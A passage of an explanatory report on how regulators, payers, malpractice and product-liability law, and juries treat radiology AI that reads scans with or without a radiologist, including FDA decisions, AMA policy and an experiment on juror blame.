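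The FDA rejected that argument. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software's error has led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. So although the FDA's definitions place a clinician alongside the software, the agency does not accept the clinician's check as a substitute for testing the software in advance. Its view of that check is more cautious than the petition's and fits the evidence on automation bias.

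The FDA also disclosed that over several years it had put every 510(k) application under one of the relevant product codes on hold, each time partly because the performance testing or results were deficient. Many of the makers already had clearance for a similar product, which the agency took as evidence that one clearance doesn't show a company can test the next product properly. Harrison.ai, in its reply to the denial, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, took the holds as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look. The holds alone can't settle the dispute, because they show only that the applications fell short of the FDA's standard, and the two sides disagree about that standard.

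Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, in place of reader studies. It argues that reader studies are costly and often unlike clinical practice, and that clinicians routinely verify the software's output. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology, a professional association, also proposed that the FDA could consider relying on standalone accuracy if users must be qualified to read images without the software (ACR, 2026). Relying on standalone tests would make assistive products cheaper to bring to market, but it would also remove a test of how clinicians behave when they have the software's advice. The experiments by Dratsch and Agarwal showed that qualified radiologists can handle such advice badly.

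### Software that drafts the report

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that software that analyses an image directly still counts as a medical device. But a program that works only from the radiologist's written findings may now fall outside device regulation, even if it proposes a specific diagnosis, as long as a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the text. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that such a program would have counted as a device under the previous guidance.

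According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), one legal condition for excluding software from device regulation is that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. A company that wants the exclusion therefore has a reason to build its product around a clinician's check, and would lose the exclusion if it removed that check.

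Software that drafts a report from the image itself remains a device, and the FDA has begun to help companies develop it. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two products that draft reports on chest X-rays. Breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency and priority review, but does not permit it to sell the product. Cognita, which belongs to the large practice Radiology Partners, received the designation for its product in March. The designation for Aidoc's First Read covers four life-threatening findings and became public on 25 June. For now, clinics use these tools only in research studies.

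Both products leave radiologists to review the draft. They may have more to check than before, because a drafted report could contain any of thousands of findings. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, found them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and she worries that her colleagues will simply accept mediocre drafts. If the FDA authorises these products without a test of each finding, it will rely on radiologists to catch errors that no study tested for, which it declined to do when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition.

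### Who may interpret an image

Mammograms have the strictest rule. eCFR's *Quality standards*, regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, require a written report of every examination that names the physician who interpreted it. Before reading independently, that physician normally needs a state medical licence, either certification or at least three months of formal training, 60 hours of education in mammography, and 240 supervised readings within six months. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 mammograms every two years.

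The rule requires the report to name the interpreting physician, but that provision does not require a signature. The signature requirement is in the eCFR's definition of direct supervision, under which the supervising physician confirms a trainee's diagnosis and signs the report. The difference hardly matters for AI, because an AI-only read has no interpreting physician to name and is therefore excluded however accurate the software is.

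The evidence for AI is strongest in breast screening, but American law also gives hospitals the least discretion there. Katz wanted hospitals to press New York state for permission, but a state cannot waive a federal rule. The 960-reading minimum would be another obstacle. If software passed only a tenth of scans to radiologists, a clinic would have to screen about 9,600 women every two years to keep each radiologist qualified, unless the radiologist also read mammograms from elsewhere.

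The closest thing to a general signature rule for medical images is a condition that hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare. It requires the radiologist or other practitioner who interprets images to sign the reports of those interpretations, and FindLaw's *Condition of participation* shows the wording still in force in January 2025. Read literally, the rule requires practitioners to sign their own interpretations but doesn't require every image to have one. The instructions that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives hospital inspectors are stricter. *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) says that all reports need the signature of the practitioner "who reads and evaluates the findings of the study", so a radiologist who signed a batch of AI reports without opening the images would not comply.

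According to CMS, a hospital's medical staff decides which tests need a radiologist's specialised knowledge, and other authorised practitioners may interpret the rest. Federal hospital rules would let emergency doctors sign AI-assisted reads of simple fractures if the medical staff agreed. They leave much less room for unsigned reports. The rule is formally a condition of participation in Medicare, but a hospital can lose its place in the programme for a serious breach, so few could ignore it.

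State licensing law is broader and less certain. New York defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing disease, and reserves it for people with a licence or other legal authority. Software can't hold a medical licence. CMS reminds its inspectors that even a qualified radiologist who reads remotely must meet the requirements of the state where the hospital is.

It is less clear that a program practises medicine when it reports an image. Laboratory machines count blood cells without a doctor examining every sample, and states do not treat the printed result as unlicensed practice. If an AI-only read is a similar test result, licensing law may not apply to it. The use of LumineticsCore in American clinics suggests that licensing law does not rule out such reads entirely. If the read is a diagnosis, a hospital would need state law to change, so Katz's idea of lobbying New York would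 make sense.

### What Medicare pays for

Medicare divides the price of an imaging test into a technical component, which covers the scan, including equipment and staff, and a professional component, which covers the physician's interpretation. Under eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's medical record.

Palmetto GBA, a contractor that handles Medicare claims, distinguishes an interpretation with a full written report from a mere "review" in *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients*. Medicare doesn't pay a separate fee for the review because its payment for the emergency visit already covers it. But this rule has been imperfectly enforced. HHS OIG's *Medicare Payments for Diagnostic Radiology Services in Emergency Departments* found that in 2008 Medicare wrongly allowed $29 million of claims for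 interpreting CT and MRI scans in hospital emergency departments, 19 per cent of the total, because the documentation was insufficient. For X-rays the figure was $9 million, or 14 per cent.

If no physician interprets an image, nobody can properly bill for the professional component. The written-report condition is worded to cover only that fee, not the technical component, so the hospital does not automatically lose the payment for the scan. But it might have trouble defending a claim for a scan whose report breaks Medicare's hospital rules.

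Without a radiologist, no one collects the professional fee, which removes much of the incentive to drop her. Suppose, with invented figures, that Medicare pays $100 for a scan and $40 for its interpretation, all of which goes to the radiologist, and that the software costs $5 per scan. The hospital has $95 left towards the cost of the scan whether or not a radiologist reads it. If the software reads the scan alone, Medicare saves the $40. If the software instead helps the radiologist read more scans in a day, whoever bills for her work keeps the extra fees.

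This payment rule makes an AI-only read financially unrewarding but does not forbid it. The incentive is weaker where a hospital has a fixed budget or pays its radiologists more than their fees bring in. The rule also protects physicians generally more than radiologists specifically. An old edition of the Medicare claims manual, *Payment Conditions for Radiology Services* (2003), requires contractors to pay for the professional component regardless of the physician's specialty.

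Relying more heavily on software would also add to hospitals' costs, because ACR says Medicare and other payers provide no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring clinical AI. Large institutions may be able to absorb the cost, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. The London screening services needed their research team to notice and correct a badly set threshold, and a small clinic would have to find someone to do the same job without reimbursement.

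### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, like American device law, applies to the product and its stated purpose. *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of literature from 2022 to 2025, reports that legal analyses consistently classify radiology AI as high-risk and hold the radiologist ultimately responsible for the diagnosis. ChestLink has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, so the review overstates the legal barrier when it describes fully autonomous diagnostic systems as "neither legally permissible nor clinically validated".

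Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risk, its autonomy and the context in which it is used.

Article 14 does not mention a physician's signature or expressly require a person to approve every output from a medical device. It does normally require at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The lack of a similar rule for medical images suggests that a hospital might comply by having clinicians monitor the software's results, with the power to overrule it or switch it off. A regulator could still decide that software reading cancer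 scans needs closer supervision.

According to National Law Review, the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Britain's rule applies more directly to individual images. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure to radiation. The regulations assign such tasks to trained people authorised by the employer, which leaves little room for an AI-only read. But the evaluator need not be a doctor, and radiographers with extra training already report many X-rays in the NHS. The regulations cover X-rays, CT and mammograms but not ultrasound or MRI, which use no ionising radiation. Their purpose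 is to justify and control radiation exposure, so they are a poor guide to where a human reader adds the most.

### Whose interests the rules serve

Rules that require a physician's interpretation also guarantee work for physicians, so radiologists have a reason to defend these rules whether or not their review helps patients.

The College's letter to the FDA gives this suspicion some support. ACR asked the agency to keep or strengthen the petition's requirement that users be able to interpret images independently, and gave radiologists and other imaging physicians as examples. It also wanted makers of exempted software to take part in an independent national registry, such as its own Assess-AI. It requested public summaries of each product and suggested that its own website could host them.

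The profession responds that patients need these protections. Radiologists who wrote to the College feared that an exemption would shift responsibility for safety from makers and the FDA to clinics, many of which cannot test software themselves. They also argued that clearance of one product is poor evidence about a company's next one. The FDA, which has no radiology income to protect, gave the same reason in its denial. This reasoning supports keeping premarket review but does not show that a physician must read every image.

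The letter also shows that the College does not oppose AI as such. The College set out conditions under which the FDA could grant the petition, and its suggestion to rely on standalone tests would help more assistive products reach the market. Radiologists would then have more tools, each of which would still need a qualified reader. A profession would want that outcome whether it was guarding its income or sincerely believed in the value of its check, so the letter doesn't show which motive the College had.

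Companies lobbied for their own interests too. Harrison.ai has nine FDA clearances, so it already met the petition's requirement of an earlier clearance, which a newcomer would not have met. Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it, according to Carey.

Radiologists' self-interest is a weaker explanation for the origin of the older rules. The FDA issued its first mammography regulations in 1993, before even early computer-aided detection programs had reached clinics, so it can't have written them to keep AI out. The hospital and payment rules also let other physicians interpret many images, which radiologists seeking a monopoly would not have wanted. Self-interest may better explain why radiologists do not press for changes now that the software has improved.

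In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and never make decisions autonomously. The policies are most explicit about insurers, opposing autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians' review in coverage decisions. The AMA's announcement does not mention imaging. The policies have no legal force, but the AMA has influence beyond lobbying because it maintains the billing codes that doctors use. Its criteria for a standard code include FDA clearance of any device that needs it, as ACR notes, so a company without clearance may also struggle to get its product paid for.

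The AMA describes physician oversight as essential whenever AI is used in patient care. On that principle, no trial result would be enough to remove the radiologist's signature. A rule based only on safety could instead specify how accurate software must be before it may report an image without a physician.

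## How malpractice law assigns responsibility for a missed finding

Even without rules requiring a physician, a hospital would still have to answer in court for the cancers it missed. Suppose a man of 60 has a chest CT scan for a persistent cough. AI software and a radiologist both clear the scan, although it shows a small, early lung cancer. Fourteen months later, a second scan shows that the cancer has spread. Apart from the software, this is a typical claim. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Anderson, Torreggiani and colleagues, 2020) cites a British review in which most claims against radiology alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis.

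American law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), and no federal statute divides responsibility between the physician and the software's maker. A lawyer for a patient whose finding was missed would probably start with an ordinary negligence claim against the radiologist and then consider the hospital and the developer.

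### What the patient has to prove

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (Ungureanu, Matei and Malita, 2025) lists four elements of a malpractice claim: duty, breach, causation and loss. Duty is the easiest to prove when a finding is missed. A radiologist who interprets a scan owes the patient a duty of care even if they never meet, and her signature shows that she interpreted it.

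Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would do in the same circumstances. Missing a cancer is not automatically a breach, because some early tumours are obvious only to someone who already knows where they are. Each side would hire radiologists to testify about whether a careful reader would have seen the tumour.

English and Irish law give doctors extra room to disagree with one another. Under the *Bolam* judgment of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible group of doctors in her specialty accepts. That group can be very small. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1995 case in which 11 surgeons out of 1,000 were enough. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Bolitho* (1997) that judges may reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. Radiologists who routinely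 signed the software's all-clears without opening the images might fail that test, even if the practice were common.

Both sides could use the software's all-clear as evidence. The radiologist's lawyer would say that even a program built to find nodules missed this one, so it must have been hard to see. The patient's lawyer would say that the radiologist relied on the program, and might ask how long she had the scan open. The PRAIM study timed each read, and a hospital's own records could provide similar evidence.

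The radiologist could not easily blame the software for a missed finding. According to Health Imaging, Jonathan Mezrich, a radiologist at Yale, argues that the law treats decision-support software as the radiologist's instrument, so she is responsible for its mistakes. If a court saw the software as an assistant instead, it could hold her responsible as the supervisor. The choice of analogy makes little difference in this case, because she made the final determination.

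Causation can be harder to prove than breach. Suppose a radiologist misses a man's cancer on a first scan, and the delay in treatment cuts his chance of surviving for five years from 80 to 30 per cent. The traditional test asks whether prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved him. He passes it, but he would fail if his chance had been below half even with prompt treatment. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent, and the House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance. Many American states allow such claims, but others don't.

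The last element is loss, or damage. The man can claim only for harm the delay caused, such as harsher treatment, lost earnings and a shorter life. He would have needed some treatment and time off work even if the radiologist had found the tumour on the first scan.

### Following or rejecting the software's advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how the standard of care applies to a physician who receives advice from AI. It sets out the likely results in eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

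| The AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No injury, no liability | Injury and liability |
| Standard care, but wrong | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, and right | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care, but wrong | Injury and liability | No injury, no liability |

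The physician is liable in only two of the eight cases, where she departs from standard care and this harms the patient. If she follows standard care and it turns out to be wrong for the patient, he is injured but has no good claim.

Malpractice law gives physicians a reason to ignore good advice from AI. An AI might recommend unusual care for 100 patients and be right about 90 of them. If every wrong choice causes an injury, a physician who always follows the advice injures 10 patients, all of whom can sue her. If she always rejects it, she injures 90, none of whom has a good claim. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions physicians would have made anyway, which gives up much of its possible benefit.

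The table fits treatment better than image reading, because an oncologist can look up the standard dose of a drug before deciding, while no one can look up the standard reading of a particular scan. Expert opinion about the nodule determines where the man's case belongs in the table. If a careful radiologist would have seen the nodule, the software's all-clear was non-standard and wrong, and the radiologist is liable for following it. If a careful radiologist would also have missed it, the all-clear was standard but wrong, and nobody is liable for the reading.

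Suppose instead that the software had flagged the nodule and the radiologist had dismissed the flag. The patient's lawyer would have a record of the warning the radiologist overruled, and in experiments mock jurors have blamed radiologists more in that situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that she could defend herself by showing that she honestly disagreed with the flag, as long as her report mentioned the lesion. But to get that protection, she would have to comment on every false alarm. Anderson and colleagues expect this to increase her workload considerably, which would remove part of the reason for buying the software.

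The standard of care can also change. If most careful radiologists come to use a nodule detector, a patient could argue that reading without one is negligent, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says the standard may come to include AI. The change may be slow. Ungureanu and colleagues give an estimate of about 17 years for a new AI practice to help redefine the accepted standard. Until then, the standard is for a radiologist to read the scan, and a hospital that stops having one do so departs from it.

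### The same scan without a radiologist

Suppose the hospital lets the software report the man's scan alone. He would suffer the same injury but have no radiologist, the most obvious defendant, to sue. He couldn't sue the software instead, because software has no legal duties and no money to pay damages. He could still sue the doctor who ordered the scan, but she would argue that she was entitled to rely on the report, as she would have relied on a radiologist's.

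If an autonomous AI misses a finding, the hospital or the developer could be held responsible. Mezrich expects courts to hold the facility that hosts the algorithm responsible under enterprise liability, which makes an organisation answer for the harm its activities cause. This is a prediction, since he also says that the law on autonomous AI is not yet established.

The familiar basis for holding a hospital liable is that an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. A hospital that employs the radiologist would therefore usually have to pay for her mistake. Many American radiologists belong to independent groups, and the hospital may then avoid liability unless the patient had no way of knowing that the radiologist wasn't an employee. In either case, a person must have been negligent. A court could extend the rule to software, but it would then have to decide what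 it means for a program to be negligent.

The other route is to sue the hospital for its own negligence. American courts have recognised since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) that hospitals owe patients duties of their own. Ungureanu and colleagues say that a hospital could share responsibility for choosing an unsuitable AI system. The man's lawyer would ask whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients and kept checking its error rate afterwards. Without such checks, the hospital would have trouble defending itself if a drift in scores, like the one at the London screening services, had led the software to clear too many scans.

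The plaintiff's simplest argument would be that the hospital should not have removed the radiologist. Other hospitals keep one, as they are expected to under Medicare's hospital rules, and the software is probably labelled for use with one. The hospital could respond with evidence that the software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do. That evidence is relevant to whether its decision was reasonable, but it might not persuade a jury that has seen the tumour on a scan no doctor opened.

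The plaintiff would still have to prove that a radiologist would have caught the tumour, which may be difficult if people and software miss the same cancers. In the British mammography data from Kelly and colleagues, the first human readers caught only about 8 per cent of the cancers that the software missed. That figure includes cancers found years later and doesn't cover lung cancer, and a court would also want evidence about this nodule, not just an average. But the figure shows how a hospital could win even if it admitted that leaving out the radiologist was careless.

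It is possible that nobody would be liable. If the hospital chose well-tested software, monitored it properly, and had good reason to use it without a radiologist, a missed nodule might be one of the errors everyone expected. The patient would then get no compensation, just as he would get none if a careful radiologist had missed the nodule.

For the hospital, the larger difference is that its one decision to adopt the software now covers every scan. Proof that it made that decision carelessly would help every patient whose cancer the software missed, whereas a radiologist's lapse one day is not evidence that she read badly the next.

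### The claim against the developer

The man could also sue the company that made the software, whether or not a radiologist signed. To win a negligence claim, he would have to prove that the company was careless. A product liability claim, which holds a maker responsible for harm caused by its defective product, can be easier because it may not require proof of fault, but a court must first accept that the software is a product.

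Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program that scored defendants' risk for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. Neither case involved a medical device, and software that the FDA regulates as a device looks more like a product than the bail program does. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies digital information at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving towards holding AI companies responsible (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

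The man must next prove a defect, which can lie in how the maker built the individual item, in its design, or in its warnings. A wrong answer alone does not prove one. If software misses 5 cancers in every 100 and its maker discloses this, a single miss may be the product working as intended. To show that the design was defective, he would in many states have to identify a reasonable alternative. He might propose a lower threshold for flagging a scan, but the company would reply that this would send many more healthy people for follow-up scans and biopsies.

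His lawyers could run the same scan through other companies' programs, a test that Ungureanu and colleagues discuss. It would help his case if several of them found the nodule, though a newer program's success wouldn't prove that the older one was unreasonable when the company sold it. His case would be stronger if his lawyers could show a pattern, such as a high miss rate on one type of scanner that the company knew about and didn't disclose. Much of that evidence belongs to the company, which may try to protect it as a trade secret.

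Plaintiffs have won cases about medical software when the fault was plain. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a Washington appeals court upheld damages against the maker of a heart monitor after a software fault overheated a catheter and burned a patient's heart. It is much harder to say that a program has malfunctioned when it misses a faint nodule.

Having a radiologist read the scan gives the company another defence. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician, who then decides what to do for the patient. A company that told radiologists its software performed poorly on small nodules would have a good defence against a claim that it failed to warn the man. In an AI-only read, no radiologist receives the warning, so the company would have to argue that telling the hospital or the ordering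 doctor was enough.

Federal law can block the claim too. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and a damages award can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bar overrides most state claims about the safety of devices that went through full premarket approval. Claims that the maker broke the federal requirements can still proceed. The Court had ruled differently on 510(k) devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because the FDA cleared them as equivalent to an earlier device without reviewing their safety in the same way.

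Most radiology AI has only 510(k) clearance, which would probably not stop a patient from suing its maker. If the AI read images without a radiologist, the maker's liability would depend on how the product was authorised. The effect of De Novo authorisation on state claims is less settled, but full premarket approval would give the company strong protection. The patient could then lose most of his claim against the developer while also having no radiologist to sue.

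### How little the courts have decided

Nearly all of this is reasoning from older cases. Ungureanu and colleagues describe a lack of precedents on the use of AI in diagnostic imaging. AJMC says that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI, but gives no example of a verdict about a missed finding.

The decided case that Bettelheim cites, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, concerned a program that screened people for heart abnormalities, not radiology. The wrongful-death suit reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, and the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason the same way, a developer can protect itself by keeping a physician in the workflow and writing the physician's responsibility into the contract. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who studies malpractice litigation,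 told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals "holding the bag".

The shortage of verdicts is weak evidence that AI causes few injuries. A missed cancer can take years to appear and a lawsuit takes years more, so many errors from the recent growth in radiology AI would not have reached judgment yet. Parties also settle many malpractice claims, often confidentially. For now, hospital lawyers advising on AI-only reads have no settled rule about who pays when one goes wrong, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep having a radiologist sign the report.

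### New product rules in Europe and a warning in Britain

The European Union has answered through legislation some of the questions that American courts are still working out. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software and AI systems as products. If the man lived in the EU and the hospital used software put on the market after that date, his lawyers would not have to argue that the software was a product.

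The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely. The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. A radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, although the company may try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or the hospital. If the software was defective, the Alabama result would therefore be hard to reproduce under the directive.

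A patient who sues the software's maker under the EU Product Liability Directive would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect software to find every nodule, so a court would have to decide how many missed nodules make it defective, and might well compare the software with a radiologist.

The EU dropped a second proposal that dealt with negligence. The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

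The failed proposal would have done little for the man in the original case. Its preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice, as when a radiologist signs after seeing the software's result. The Commission was proposing to treat the physician's decision as breaking the causal link between the software and the injury. The proposal could have helped the patient if the software had reported the scan alone.

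In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, warned in June 2026 that doctors could be held liable for AI's errors. One of its examples, according to Arab48, was software that misses a lung tumour. The society says current British law allows courts to hold the doctor fully liable even when the wrong decision came from the AI. It wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that patients could also claim against developers.

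The society's members have an obvious interest in that change. The state normally pays damages for negligence by NHS hospital staff, so few of them would have to pay a patient like this one themselves, but a doctor would still face an allegation of negligence and perhaps her professional regulator. Making the developer liable would also leave the standard of care as it is, so it would not excuse a radiologist who missed a visible tumour. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

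### What American doctors are asking for

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that shield physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the policy would place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor instead of the physician.

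Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants physicians protected when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they required physicians to use. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

Over the preceding month, the AMA had released two frameworks on responsibility for AI. The first, released on 13 October, covers agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. In it, the AMA said that accountability should follow each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. In a separate liability framework, the AMA divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also objected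 to contract clauses that shift vendors' losses to others, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA argued there that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of how companies develop the tools and hospitals deploy them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

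State medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, also have a say. On 12 November the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The report's priorities include modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, an announcement reproduced by cfelixcpa (2026). The two organisations start from different positions. The Federation's 2024 guidance said that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. In October the Federation convened a group to start drafting new recommendations for the boards, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), but these will be voluntary.

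Some new state laws may strengthen the physician's responsibility. KFF reports that California has enacted a law, effective January 2027, requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. The law should protect a radiologist from a hospital that wants her to accept every AI result. It could also make it harder for her to argue to a jury that the software made the decision.

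### The case against shielding physicians

The AMA's two main protections closely match the two cases in the table where a physician is liable. The protection for declining AI advice covers a physician who rejects advice that was both standard and correct, and the one for using a tool as intended could cover a physician who follows advice that was non-standard and wrong. Read broadly, the policy would leave no case in the table where a patient could recover damages from the physician.

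A narrower law could say that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, but still let the patient use expert witnesses to prove that a careful radiologist would have seen the nodule. This would do little harm and would stop lawyers from treating the software's answer as the standard of care. Legislators would have to choose between this version and the broader one, and their choice would matter much more to patients than the general principle.

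Under the broad version, the radiologist couldn't lose a lawsuit for agreeing with the software, so she would have less reason to look carefully at a scan it had cleared. However, the threat of lawsuits may not make doctors more careful in general. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020), a review of the research, reports that most studies found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care.

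The argument from compensation seems stronger. If the law moves the man's claim from the radiologist to the developer, he has to show that the software is a product and that it was defective. Federal law may also pre-empt his claim, and under the Alabama reasoning a licensing agreement could defeat it. A state could pass the shield easily but find it much harder to give patients a reliable claim against vendors, especially where federal law pre-empts state law. Patients would then bear losses that physicians' insurers now pay. Requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as the AMA demands, would help only patients who can first show that the company is liable.

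The AMA's October principle also supports holding the radiologist responsible in a case like this one, because she had the authority to overrule the software and could have prevented the harm by reading the scan correctly. The principle favours physicians more in the AMA's other example, reported by Bettelheim, in which an AI recommends treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't check. A radiologist can usually see the same image the software analysed. If she can't be expected to find a visible tumour on it, the AMA will struggle to explain why she has to review the scan at all.

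## How jurors assign blame when AI and a radiologist disagree

When a missed tumour leads to a trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care. Jurors can't read the scan themselves, so they depend on expert witnesses. Jurors also know that the patient had cancer, which the radiologist didn't know at the time.

### Judging a scan once the outcome is known

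People who know how something turned out tend to believe that they would have predicted it, an error called hindsight bias. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a 1993 study in which reviewers re-read the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. The reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41 per cent of the mammograms when they did not know about the later findings, and on 75 per cent when they did.

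Expert witnesses are open to the same bias because they know why a lawyer sent them the scan. Jurors then have the tumour pointed out to them. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has written extensively about malpractice, observed that once lay jurors can see an abnormality, it is hard to persuade them to excuse someone trained and paid to find it.

The law allows for such misses. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can review an X-ray diligently, follow every proper procedure, and still fail to see something apparent in retrospect. Jurors may struggle to tell such a miss from negligence. According to research Brady cites, the results of malpractice suits often depend on how badly the patient was hurt, not on whether the doctor was negligent.

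Radiologists are unusually exposed to this kind of judgment because a plaintiff's expert can reread the archived image years later. An analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases found diagnostic errors in 71.3 per cent of radiology claims and 27.6 per cent of those in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

An AI flag gives the plaintiff better evidence than an expert's later review of the scan. The software marked the scan before anyone knew the outcome, so the radiologist's lawyer can't attribute the finding to hindsight. By the same logic, an AI all-clear ought to help the radiologist, since the software also missed the tumour at that stage.

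### The same miss, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, tested both ideas with Grayson Baird and other colleagues in an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a malpractice suit in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain (652 participants) or a lung cancer (682). Within each case, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions that differed only in their details about AI. Participants then answered one question, which *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) quotes as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

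The table shows the percentage who did so in each version, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
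| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff rose by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and by 13 or 14 in the lung cancer case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that its size surprised the team.

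The radiologist got no comparable benefit when the AI also missed the abnormality. The plaintiff's share was slightly lower than without AI in both cases, but the differences could easily be chance. A real benefit is also possible, because each version had only about 130 readers. By a rough calculation from those numbers, the true effect of an AI miss in the brain-bleed case could be anything from an 18-point fall in the plaintiff's share to a 6-point rise.

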